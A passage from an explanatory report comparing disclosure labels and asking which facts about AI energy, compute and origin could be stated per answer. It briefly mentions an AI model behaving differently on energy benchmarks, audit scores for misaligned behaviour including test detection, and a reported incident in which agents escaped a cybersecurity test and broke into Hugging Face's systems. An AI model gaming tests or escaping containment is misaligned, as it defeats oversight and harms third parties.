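The label works alongside minimum standards that keep the least efficient products off the market. The Commission estimates that the two together cut the average household's energy bills by €317 in 2024, and it attributes 27% of the savings, or about €86, to the label. Most of the rest comes from the standards.

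Enforcement is weak, even after decades of practice. In one EU-funded project, national authorities found problems with the label or other paperwork for 82% of the products they checked in shops and 97% of those they checked online. Of the 265 products they tested in laboratories, 43% had energy performance problems beyond the permitted tolerance. The authorities had targeted suspicious products, so these rates overstate the problem in the whole market. A laboratory test typically costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model, which limits how many models they can test.

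The timing of a label also matters. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would stop requiring a printed label with every unit, because buyers see a label inside the box only after they have chosen. Shops and websites would still have to display the label before the sale. Like the label in the box, a figure under an AI answer appears after the user has chosen.

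### Carbon labels on groceries

In 2007 Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, promised to put a carbon footprint label on all 70,000 of its products. The label showed the greenhouse gases emitted over a product's life, from farm or factory to disposal. The Carbon Trust, which the British government had set up, developed the method with partners and certified the results.

Tesco abandoned the plan in 2012, after labelling about 500 products. It said that each footprint took months of work and that it had expected other supermarkets to follow, but they had not. At about 125 products a year, labelling the whole range would have taken 560 years. Shoppers also had little to compare, because most products on the shelf had no figure.

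Measurement would be much cheaper for an AI company, but the lack of comparable figures from competitors would be just as serious.

Later research has found small effects where the labels allow a comparison. Jerome Vanclay and colleagues (2011) put green, yellow and black carbon labels on 37 products in an Australian shop. Sales of black-labelled products, which had the highest footprints, fell by 6%, and sales of green-labelled ones rose by 4%. Where the green product was also the cheapest, the shift was about 20%. The study covered only one shop, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the role of price is believable.

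In a larger experiment in University of Cambridge cafeterias, Paul Lohmann and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 80,000 meal choices and found that carbon labels made people 2.7 percentage points less likely to choose a high-carbon meal. Most who switched chose a medium-carbon meal instead. Average emissions per meal fell by 4.3%.

### Privacy labels on apps

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, whether they link the data to the user's identity and whether they use it for tracking. Apple shows the answers as a label on the app's page. Google introduced a similar section in its store in 2022. Developers supply the information themselves in both stores.

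App privacy labels are often wrong. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues (2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps. Of those whose developers declared that they collected no data, 80% contained at least one tracking library, a piece of code that can send data about users to another company, and 69% contacted a known tracking service when first opened. In 2023, Mozilla compared the labels of 40 popular apps in Google's store with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies for nearly 80% of the apps.

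Some labelling errors are honest mistakes. Tianshi Li and colleagues interviewed 12 developers in 2022 and found that the developers misunderstood Apple's definitions and struggled to learn what other companies' code did inside their apps. A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model would have the same difficulty finding out how much energy each answer uses.

The labels may still have affected buyers. Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang compared the same apps on iPhones and Android phones and estimated that weekly iPhone downloads fell by about 14% after Apple introduced labels. That is a large effect given that many people never scroll down to see the labels, and Apple's preparations to restrict tracking at around the same time may explain part of it. There is less sign that developers changed their behavior. David Balash and colleagues (2022) followed app labels across Apple's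 store and found that developers rarely changed a label after publishing it.

Many false app labels remained in place even though anyone can examine the traffic leaving a phone. False AI disclosures could be harder to catch, because outsiders can't examine an AI company's servers in the same way.

### The sceptics' case

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails. It works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them clearly, and people notice, understand and use them. Most people don't want to study every decision they make, and each new disclosure competes with all the others for their attention. Simpler wording doesn't help much if the decision is complicated. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers like disclosure because it costs governments little and lets lawmakers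 appear to act, and that it can take the place of a more effective rule.

When menus in England carried calorie labels, only 6% of customers used them. A figure under every AI answer would be even easier to ignore, because someone who sends 30 messages a week would see it about 1,500 times a year and could usually do nothing about it.

Richard Craswell, another law professor, replied in 2013 that a disclosure can succeed without informing most people. If a small group of buyers switches, or a company fears that it will, the company may improve the product for everyone. By that test, trans-fat labels did well even though many shoppers never read them. Counting how many people read a label would not measure this effect.

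The complaint about complexity doesn't apply to the appliance label, because a buyer only needs to compare two letters. It is harder to judge whether disclosure displaces stronger rules. The EU combines its label with minimum standards, and the United States effectively banned trans fats after requiring labels for them. But the deadline for removing the oils that contained them came 12 years after the labelling duty, and a sceptic could reasonably argue that the label made the delay easier to accept.

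The evidence fits a limited version of each view. Information alone tends to change what people choose by a few per cent. Larger changes have come from makers who had a cheap way to improve the product and a public threshold to reach.

### How an AI answer compares

Whether people act on a label also depends on how much money is at stake. An 8-kilogram washing machine that uses 0.47 kWh per cycle instead of 0.80 kWh saves its buyer about 73 kWh a year, or about €22, assuming 220 washes and a price of €0.30 per kWh. At the same price, the electricity for Google's median text prompt costs less than a hundredth of a cent, and the provider pays for it. But Zeke Hausfather's coding agent, an example of heavy use, consumed electricity at a rate of about 1.1 MWh a year, worth roughly €330, so a figure for each long job would cover amounts that people already consider when they buy appliances.

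| Disclosure | Repeated or one-off choice | Comparable alternatives | Standard test | Independent check | Size of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories on menus | Repeated | Other dishes on the same menu | Common unit, but recipes and portions vary | Occasional | Often hundreds of kcal between dishes |
| Trans fat | Repeated | Similar products without the oils | Grams per serving, with rounding to zero | Some official checks; ingredient list also gives a clue | Risk of heart disease |
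| EU appliance label | One-off, every few years | Machines of the same capacity | Yes, with minimum performance | Some laboratory tests | Often tens of euros a year |
| Carbon on groceries | Repeated | Few labelled products at Tesco | Common method, but slow to apply | The Carbon Trust for Tesco's labels | Small per item; no direct saving for the buyer |
| Privacy of apps | Usually one-off, at download | Sometimes a similar app | No, developers fill in a form | Little before publication; later audits by researchers | Personal data, hard to value |
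| Energy of an AI answer | Repeated, often many times a day | Other models, but the quality of answers differs | None that all providers use | None that the public can rely on | Under €0.0001 of electricity for a typical text answer; several cents for a long agent job |

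## Whether users and developers change what they do

Labels tend to change people's choices by only a few per cent. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, report a much larger change after adding an energy grade to a choice between two AI models. They recruited 365 UK participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

### A choice between two models

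The participants planned a seven-day holiday for two on a budget of £2,000, with help from a chatbot. Before starting, they chose between two fictional models, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. A randomly selected group also saw each model's energy grade, on an A-to-G scale like the one on European appliances. The five-star model had an F and the three-star model had a B. Unknown to the participants, both models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

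| | Saw stars only | Saw stars and energy grade |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 | 173 |
| Chose the efficient model | 9 (4.7%) | 68 (39.3%) |
| Chose the five-star model | 183 (95.3%) | 105 (60.7%) |

The grade increased the share of people who chose the efficient model about eightfold. It multiplied the odds (the number who chose that model divided by the number who didn't) by 12.9. People who cared more about the environment responded more strongly to the grade.

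Klesel and Messer report a chi-square of 269.63, but the counts in the table give about 65. Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from what one would expect if the grade had no effect. A value of 65 is still highly significant, because chance alone would produce a value above 11 only about once in a thousand experiments.

The set-up probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. Without the grade, participants saw no reason on the screen to pick the three-star model, so almost nobody did. Real models differ in speed, price and usage limits, so some people already choose the smaller ones. Participants also had to spend at least 30 seconds on the page with the two models, while many chatbot users rarely open the model menu. A mediocre holiday plan didn't reduce their pay, since everyone received £1 for about ten minutes' work. Klesel and Messer warn that the results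 may not apply to medical, legal or financial questions, where a worse answer matters more.

People saw a grade for the whole model before they chose, so the experiment is good evidence for a model-level label. It did not test a figure under each answer.

Klesel and Messer also checked for moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel free to be less careful afterwards. Among those who saw the grade, people who chose the efficient model sent a median of 4.5 prompts, compared with 4 for the others, and the number of tokens per prompt was almost the same. This is weak evidence against licensing, because the study could easily have missed a small increase in use. With groups of 68 and 105 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.44 standard deviations or more. The estimated power, or the chance of detecting a difference as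 large as the one observed, was only 5% for the number of prompts and 12% for their length, partly because the observed differences were tiny.

People who chose the efficient model rated it lower than people who chose the five-star model rated theirs, although everyone was using the same model. Their median satisfaction was 5.33 out of 7, compared with 6 for the five-star group, and their median quality rating was 5.00, compared with 5.33. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who chose the five-star model would be more satisfied about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

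Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people expected less from the model and so thought less of its answers. That is plausible, but the participants chose their own model, and those who chose the one with three stars may already have been less enthusiastic about chatbots. The stars alone could also have lowered expectations. A better test would assign people to a model at random and vary the stars and the energy grade separately.

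### Figures shown during use

Trials of feedback during a conversation have been smaller, and their results are mixed. Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *GPTFootprint*, tested a browser extension on nine students for a week. A panel beside ChatGPT showed the energy and water they had used so far, in hours of a light bulb and cups of water. After every seven queries, a pop-up suggested a break. (In a pilot it had appeared after every three, which users found too frequent.)

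The students' average concern about the impact of their ChatGPT use rose from 3.0 to 3.55 out of 5. Four then used ChatGPT less, four used it more, and one didn't change. Total queries rose by 18.6%. One student, who had a lot of writing to do that week, increased use by 1,500%. With only nine students, one person's busy week can hide any effect of the feedback.

*A Token-Level Framework for Quantifying ChatGPT’s Environmental Impacts* reports a 19% drop in tokens with another extension, PromptFootprint, but the evidence is very thin. Three people took part in the pilot, including the high school student who wrote the paper. They used ChatGPT to create a study guide on wind turbines, which took 13 queries and 2,274 tokens without feedback, and 7 queries and 1,847 tokens with it. The paper also charts results for 15 participants, but these add no evidence because the author simulated them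 by adding random variation to the pilot results and then adjusting the averages to match. If the same people did the task both times, practice alone could explain the improvement.

The pilot does show a problem with figures for single answers. The average exchange grew from about 175 tokens to 264 because people combined several requests into one, so the figure under a typical answer would have gone up even though the energy for the whole job went down. Someone trying to keep each figure low might instead split one request into several.

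Two larger studies of students had different results. *Visualizing AI Energy Use* (2025) describes an experiment in which 168 undergraduates used versions of ChatGPT with different displays, from a footnote to an interactive energy meter. The displays made no statistically significant difference to behaviour, although some students said they had thought more about their use. In *From Awareness to Action?*, Andersen, Herklotz and colleagues (2026) found that students on an AI learning platform who saw their carbon emissions in real time had lower emissions and used fewer tokens per prompt than students who didn't. Using fewer tokens per prompt saves energy only if people don't send enough extra prompts to cancel the saving.

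Stating a fact may not be enough to change what people do. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two randomised studies, with 529 people in total, in which a language model explained recommendations unrelated to AI's own energy use. When the explanation only stated that an option was sustainable, people chose it no more often than chance. When it described the option's benefits, or what other people do, the odds of a sustainable choice roughly doubled. AI companies could use similar wording, but they have little reason to persuade people to use their products less.

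Some of these tools also showed figures that were probably far too high. GPTFootprint counted 2.9 Wh for every query, about 12 times Google's median for Gemini. The guilt several students reported was partly a response to that number. An accurate figure might instead reassure people and lead them to use chatbots more.

The effect of an accurate figure depends on what people already believe. Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, asked 77 people, many of them researchers and developers, how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as charging an iPhone. The correct answer, about 30 to 40, was not among the options, but 78% chose 50 or more, so most of them thought a prompt used less energy than it does. People who have read alarming headlines probably think it uses more than it does.

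Patkar and colleagues also report that 88.3% of respondents misjudged the energy use of chatbots, but this figure seems too high. It appears to come from a question comparing a ChatGPT query with a Google search, and to count as wrong 25 people who answered "ten times", even though the ratio is between about 7.5 and 10 by the paper's own numbers.

About 69% of the respondents wanted an energy-efficient mode, but only 39% would choose one if it performed worse. *The Invisible Cost of AI-Empowered Education* (Pelet, Taieb and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that students in several countries were interested in the carbon footprint of AI queries but mostly unwilling to change their habits.

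### Slower answers and smaller models

People seem more willing to save energy if the answer still arrives quickly. Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Slow Down*, gave 89 computing students a chatbot with five "eco modes", each slower than the last, and showed the estimated emissions with every response. Students chose the eco mode over the normal one about 45% of the time when the delay was smallest, but less than 5% of the time when it was largest. Those with strong environmental views were much more likely to accept the mildest mode, but they too were put off by the slower ones. Nearly two thirds of all students said they were unlikely to use such a system regularly.

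These were students on a computing ethics course, so they may have been more willing than most people to choose the green option. The savings they saw were also unrealistically large. The mildest mode supposedly saved about 12 grams of carbon dioxide per query, roughly 130 times the total emissions of Google's median prompt under location-based accounting. One reason is that the normal mode ran each request alone on four chips, whereas a commercial service already processes many requests together.

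Most of the delay in the mildest mode was unnecessary. Two requests shared the chips, but each token took 1.89 times as long, so the energy per answer fell by only about 5% under the study's formula. Sending the request to a data centre with cleaner electricity cut emissions per kilowatt-hour by 22% and added 0.15 seconds. A provider could make that change for everyone without asking users to wait.

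Patkar and colleagues tested a choice between models instead of speeds. For five days, 11 people used a chatbot with three modes: Performance, Balanced and Energy-Efficient. The chatbot estimated the energy use before each prompt and reported it again with the reply. They sent 155 of their 278 prompts in Energy-Efficient mode. Patkar and colleagues estimate that total energy use was 165 Wh, 47% less than if every prompt had gone to the Performance model.

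The actual saving may have been much smaller, because the study had no control group and some people might have chosen a smaller model for easy questions even without the feedback. The participants came from the researchers' own contacts and answered questions about energy every day, so they knew what the study was about. The energy figures also rest on an assumption that the smallest model used 2% as much energy per token as the largest.

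The participants saved energy mostly on their lighter requests. They used Performance mode for about a quarter of their prompts, but it accounted for about 89% of the energy. Based on these totals, if every prompt had gone to the same model, a Performance prompt would have used about 2.7 times as much energy as any other prompt on average. Three of the 11 participants used 77% of the energy. Switching dozens of small questions to the efficient mode could save less energy than switching one long job.

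This problem is worse when people feel that small savings are enough. A chart in Sustainability by Numbers' *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* shows that asking ChatGPT 50,000 fewer questions, about 14 years' worth at ten a day, saves less carbon than replacing household light bulbs. A person who gives up asking questions but leaves a coding agent running all day would save more by running the agent less.

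There is little evidence yet on how feedback affects programmers, who often use agents. ShiftMag's *This IDE Plugin Shows the Energy Cost of Your AI Prompts* describes PRISM, a code editor plugin that estimates the energy used by AI prompts. Its makers theorize that programmers will become more careful, but they don't report results. PRISM also adds input and output tokens together, which could greatly overstate the energy for an agent that mostly rereads stored text.

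The trials also don't show whether any effect lasts. The GPTFootprint trial ran for only a week. In the five-day study, average awareness rose from 3.27 to 4.44 out of 5, but the score dipped slightly in the middle, and only nine of the 11 participants answered on the last day. Patkar and colleagues say in one place that people visited the energy dashboard most on the first day and in another that they used it most on the fifth, so we can't tell from the visits whether people were losing interest.

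Patkar and colleagues also warn of rebound effects, in which people who get a weaker answer try again or move to a larger model. The size of this problem depends on how much less energy the smaller model uses. If it uses a tenth of the energy, trying it first saves energy as long as fewer than nine in ten requests need a second attempt on the large model. If it uses half the energy, the saving disappears once half the requests need one.

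### What a change in behaviour would save

Suppose that the shift in the holiday experiment lasted, and that the efficient model used a tenth of the energy. If each request to the large model uses one unit, the average energy per request is:

Without the grade: 0.953 × 1 + 0.047 × 0.1 = 0.958

With the grade: 0.607 × 1 + 0.393 × 0.1 = 0.646

Total energy use would fall by about a third. If the efficient model used a quarter of the energy, which is close to the estimated ratio between Anthropic's Haiku and Opus, the saving would be 27%.

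This calculation assumes that people switch from the large model as often for heavy requests as for light ones, and the five-day study suggests they don't. In Garland and Heneghan's model of university use, a tenth of requests use 58% of the energy. If people kept the large model for all of those requests and switched only for lighter ones, the saving would fall from a third to about 15%. If the effect in ordinary use were also a tenth as large as in the experiment, the saving would be less than 2%.

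Even the full saving of a third would disappear if people sent 48% more requests. That could happen regardless of the label, since chatbot use has been growing quickly.

The table compares some other ways to save energy. Each row starts with every request going to the large model. The rows on length use the energy formula from the five-day study for a 100-token prompt and a 300-token answer. The other two rows use the share of energy from the university model.

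| Change | Fall in total energy |
|---|---|
| Every prompt is half as long | 4% |
| Every answer is half as long | 43% |
| The heaviest tenth of requests use half as much energy | 29% |
| All lighter requests go to a model that uses a tenth of the energy | 38% |

Shortening a prompt saves very little energy, because the model uses much more energy to write a token than to read one. Most prompts are already short, and in the eco-mode study, Kim and colleagues found that 98.2% had fewer than 128 tokens. Adding "answer in two sentences" makes a prompt slightly longer but could save far more energy than trimming it.

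The last row describes automatic routing, in which software sends each request to the smallest model that can handle it. If one in ten of the lighter requests failed on the small model and had to be rerun on the large one, the saving would still be about 34%. Routing doesn't depend on users noticing a label or caring about energy. Klesel and Messer suggest routing as an alternative to asking people to choose a model, and would let informed users override it. They also suggest making the small model the default.

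Routing also has drawbacks. It can send a hard question to a model that gives a worse answer, and the user may not know that a better model was available. A provider that wants to cut its own costs may also set the standard for answer quality too low. A router and a label could work well together. The router would choose the model, and the label would show which model it chose and how much energy the alternative would use.

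### Why developers already save energy

AI companies have strong reasons to save energy whether or not they publish figures. *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* (Gomes, 2025) reports that the energy used for Google's median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in 12 months, while its carbon footprint fell 44-fold. The median prompt used 0.24 Wh at the end of that period, which implies about 8 Wh at the start.

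Google announced these reductions in August 2025, together with its first detailed figures, so public reaction to the figures can't have caused them. Google more likely made them to cut costs. A company that serves twice as many people with each chip roughly halves both its electricity use per answer and the number of chips it needs. No plausible effect of a label on users comes close to a 33-fold reduction.

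However, the 33-fold fall applies only to the median text prompt in the Gemini apps, and Google's total electricity use was still rising. Gomes reports that Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, although their energy emissions fell by 12%. These figures cover the whole business and a different period from the 33-fold fall, so they don't measure the change in Gemini's energy use.

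ITK Dev connects the two trends with Jevons' paradox, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and so increases total use. This may explain part of the growth, but rising use doesn't prove it, because people might have used AI more even if each answer had still needed as much energy. To measure the effect of efficiency, researchers would need to know how much of the growth came from lower prices and from features that high energy costs would have ruled out.

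Disclosure could change companies' behavior most where saving money doesn't also reduce environmental impact. A company may find it cheaper to use electricity from a gas plant than to wait for clean power. Companies that charge by the token, unlike those with flat subscriptions, have little reason to discourage long answers. Competition on benchmark scores also favors models that use more tokens for reasoning. Published figures might give companies a reason to consider the environmental impact of these choices, but only if someone with influence over the companies uses the figures.

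### What buyers and rankings can add

Large customers are better placed than individuals to use energy figures. A public authority may choose one model for thousands of employees and can ask detailed questions before it signs a contract. In *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's state-owned printing and digital security company, compared 39 models using MÖVE, their benchmark for assessing models for the German public sector.

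The models' estimated energy use ranged from 0.647 to 40.6 Wh per request, a 63-fold difference, with a median of about 1.8 Wh. The tasks included summarising documents, answering questions and identifying topics in German texts. An authority that made a million requests a month would use about 0.65 MWh a month with the model that used the least energy and 41 MWh with the one that used the most.

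These are rough estimates from EcoLogits, which doesn't count input tokens. This matters more when the task is to summarise long documents. Smaller models generally used less energy, but size didn't fully explain the differences because some models wrote much longer answers.

A ranking like this rewards companies for only some improvements. A provider could move up by releasing a smaller model or making its answers shorter. But if it halved its energy use with better batching, its estimated use would stay the same, because EcoLogits has no data on how the provider runs its servers. Rankings based on measured figures from providers would give companies a better incentive.

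Buyers can sometimes save energy without accepting worse results, but they would miss those savings if they compared only accuracy. In MÖVE's test of knowledge about German parties' positions, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini tied for first place with DeepSeek's much larger R1. Scimex's *Some AI prompts cost the Earth more than others* reports research in which some models produced four times the emissions of others with similar accuracy.

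MÖVE also scores what companies disclose. Dalerci and colleagues checked public documents for answers to 21 questions and gave no points for missing information, one for a partial answer and two for a clear one. Total scores ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42. Computing and energy scored lowest, with a mean of 11.5%. Providers had disclosed nothing about the energy used in training for about 85% of the models, and had published no method of measurement for about 80%.

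Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored only slightly higher overall than those that hadn't, and the difference was mainly in information about how to use their models. Signatories may still be following the Code, because it lets them give energy data to regulators in confidence. But so far the Code has done little to help public authorities compare models.

A broader measure of openness has also worsened. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI companies out of 100 on how open they are about subjects such as training data, computing and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may be due to new questions and the addition of less open companies.

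In theory, competition can push companies to disclose without a law. Suppose four companies' models use 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 4 Wh per answer, and none of the companies publishes its figure. A buyer who knows only the average would expect 1.35 Wh from each. The three companies below that average would look better if they published their figures, and the buyer could then infer that the fourth company's model uses the most energy. Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if buyers care about the figure, believe it and treat a missing figure as a bad sign.

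Developers showed a brief sign of change in 2025, when OpenAI, Mistral and Google published per-query figures within about three months of one another. But most of the companies covered in Earth911's *Your AI Carbon Footprint* didn't publish figures, and this seems to have done them little harm. A large buyer could change that by giving any model without a verified figure the lowest energy score in a tender.

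### How to improve a figure without saving energy

Once a figure affects sales or reputation, companies have a reason to improve it in the easiest way. A median is especially easy to change if a company calculates it as Google does, by reporting the average for whichever model answered the middle prompt.

Suppose a company has a small model that uses 0.2 Wh per prompt and a large one that uses 2 Wh. If the small model answers 49% of prompts, the middle prompt is answered by the large model and the reported median is 2 Wh. If the small model's share rises to 51%, the median drops to 0.2 Wh. The company could announce a tenfold improvement, although the mean would have fallen by only 3%, from 1.12 to 1.08 Wh. There is no evidence that Google's 33-fold fall happened this way, but the median alone isn't enough to rule it out.

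The size of a reported reduction also depends on the starting date. For example, a company's typical prompt might use 2 Wh until the launch of a larger model raises the figure to 8 Wh, and later improvements might then cut it to 0.24 Wh. Energy use fell 33-fold if measured from just after the launch, but about eightfold if measured from just before it. A company that publishes a figure every quarter has much less freedom to choose a flattering comparison.

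Companies can also change what counts as an answer. A chatbot might stop halfway and ask whether the user wants more detail. If a full answer uses 0.40 Wh and each half uses 0.22 Wh, the figure per answer falls by 45%, but a user who asks for both halves uses 10% more energy. A company could also move small tasks from its data centres to people's laptops. Its figure would fall even if the laptops were less efficient, because the figure excludes users' devices.

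Developers could also game a standard test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Similarly, an AI model that recognised the prompts in an energy benchmark could reason briefly during the test and at much greater length for customers. Testers could make this harder by keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly, and by checking whether test answers are shorter than answers to similar questions from ordinary users.

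## Which facts about an AI system can be stated per answer

Six questions extend the four conditions in the first section and help to judge which facts could accompany an AI answer:

- Does it vary between answers?
- Can the provider measure it when the answer appears?
- Does it add up across answers to a meaningful total?
- Can readers compare it between providers?
- Can an outsider check it?
- Can the reader act on it?

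Energy use varies from answer to answer, can be measured, and can be added up across answers. It is harder to compare between providers, because they count different equipment, and harder to check, because outsiders rarely have access to the meter readings. Readers can act on the figure mainly when they give an AI system tasks that need a lot of computation.

A fact can be useful without passing every test. An allergen warning on a biscuit helps someone with an allergy, even though it can't be summed across biscuits. Summing matters only if someone needs a total. But a fact that never varies between a model's answers usually belongs in the model menu.

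### Tokens, effort and model version

Software developers already receive some facts about the computation behind each answer. When a program calls a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the response includes the model's name and the number of tokens the model read and wrote. It typically also shows how many input tokens were cached, and often how many output tokens were used for hidden reasoning. The big providers don't usually return the full text of the reasoning, the type of chip, the batch size, the number of parameters or the energy used. People who use the chat apps see even less, often just the model's name.

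Token counts vary between answers, and the provider can count them exactly. But they are hard to compare between providers, because providers split text into tokens differently and a token takes much more computing on a large model than on a small one. A common estimate is two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses, so a 300-token answer takes about 6 trillion operations on a model with 10 billion parameters and 180 trillion on one with 300 billion. A provider could report operations instead of tokens, but anyone could then divide the operations by the number of tokens to work out the model's size, which most companies keep secret. Outsiders also cannot easily verify the count of hidden tokens.

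Reasoning effort is a setting, such as "low" or "high", that controls how long a model works before it answers. Knowing the setting helps a user decide whether to try a hard question again with more effort. The labels aren't comparable between companies, because each company decides what "high" means.

The model version may be the most useful of these facts, although it isn't a measurement. Some apps switch between models without asking, so two answers in one conversation can come from different models. If each answer named the exact version, readers could look up the figures that apply to the whole model, such as its energy rating, training emissions and safety test results, and the answer wouldn't need to list them.

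### Training compute as a sign of danger

Several laws use the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which models need extra safety rules. They count arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. For the main stage of training, a common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters that reads 20 trillion tokens would take:

6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

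The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so this model's developer would have extra duties. The model would fall well below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which set safety rules for the most advanced models.

Lawmakers like training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to agree first on how to test for danger. But it has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses which measures AI companies should use if they agree to slow down. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new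 performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computing. If algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every six months, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations one year would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ the next. A fixed threshold would miss the later model, although it would be just as capable.

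Other measures taken early in training have a similar weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, with lower values being better. Kaplan objects that this ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve problems and follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, compared with 149 for o3, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

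Capability isn't the same as danger either. 机器之心 also reports Anthropic's scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits of four models. The scores improved as the models became larger and more capable, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested. If the pattern is real, the model that took the most computing may be the least likely to misbehave on its own but still the most dangerous if a criminal uses it.

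Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10²⁵. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also says that the 10²⁶ threshold alone left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that July 2026 incident, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

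David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. He puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That is at least ten times the figure Anthropic gave for most of its recent models. Both figures could be right, since Anthropic's doesn't cover all of its models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest Claude models may still exceed 10²⁶.

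A low threshold works best as a first filter for deciding which models regulators examine more closely. The underlying figure makes a poor label because it is the same on every answer, few readers could interpret it, and a higher number may not mean more risk.

Detailed computing records can still be useful if they go to auditors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the chip time, type, user and model of every workload. Auditors would check the log, and the public would see only the share of computing that each kind of work uses. In their example, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's computing in normal times and 20% if the company has agreed to slow down. They estimate that strict auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the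 pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how the company divides its computing. These totals show a company's priorities, which a figure for a single answer could not show.

### Marks of AI origin

The EU already requires one kind of per-answer disclosure. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry a mark that software can read. The duties have applied in stages:

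| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | The European Commission published the final version of a voluntary code of practice |
| 2 August 2026 | New AI systems had to mark their output; chatbots had to tell users that they were dealing with AI; deepfakes needed a visible label |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty extended to systems already on the market before 2 August |

The law also requires a visible label on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text or taken editorial control of it. The code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content covers both the companies that build AI systems and those that use them (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). More than 180 organisations appeared on the first list of signatories (European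 Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

A company that doesn't mark its output can face the same maximum fine as a provider that fails to document its model. Systems that only help with editing and don't substantially change the input are exempt from the marking requirement. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) notes that common technical standards for marks and detectors were still unfinished at the December deadline.

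Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes two kinds of mark. Text from the company's newer models contains a watermark, and generated files can carry signed data about their origin. Anthropic applies the marks worldwide, so the EU rule also affects users outside the EU.

The text watermark is a secret statistical pattern in the choice of words. In a simplified version, a secret key divides the possible next words at each step into two equal groups, green and red, and the model slightly favours green. Someone who doesn't know the key will choose green words about half the time. If 140 of 200 words are green, the passage almost certainly came from the model, because the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in a hundred million. If 14 of 20 words are green, the proportion is the same, but that probability is about 6%.

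Short passages give weak evidence of a watermark. Factual passages are also hard to watermark, because the model can't choose a different word for the capital of France. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, reports that Anthropic acknowledges both problems, although the mark survives copying and some editing. Experts reject the claim that watermarks make AI writing worse, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

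The best-known system for files is Content Credentials, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies. Software that follows the standard attaches a signed record to an image, showing which tool made it and how people later edited it. If someone alters the record, the signature no longer matches. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and some websites remove it when a user uploads the file. The signature also doesn't show that a picture is truthful, because a genuine photograph with valid credentials can have a false caption.

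A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short, a user may have rewritten it, or it may come from an open model whose owner switched the watermark off. A mark also doesn't prove that the ideas came from a machine, because it can appear on human writing that Claude has edited (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*). In August 2026 Anthropic had not yet published its detection tools, so outsiders couldn't check for the mark.

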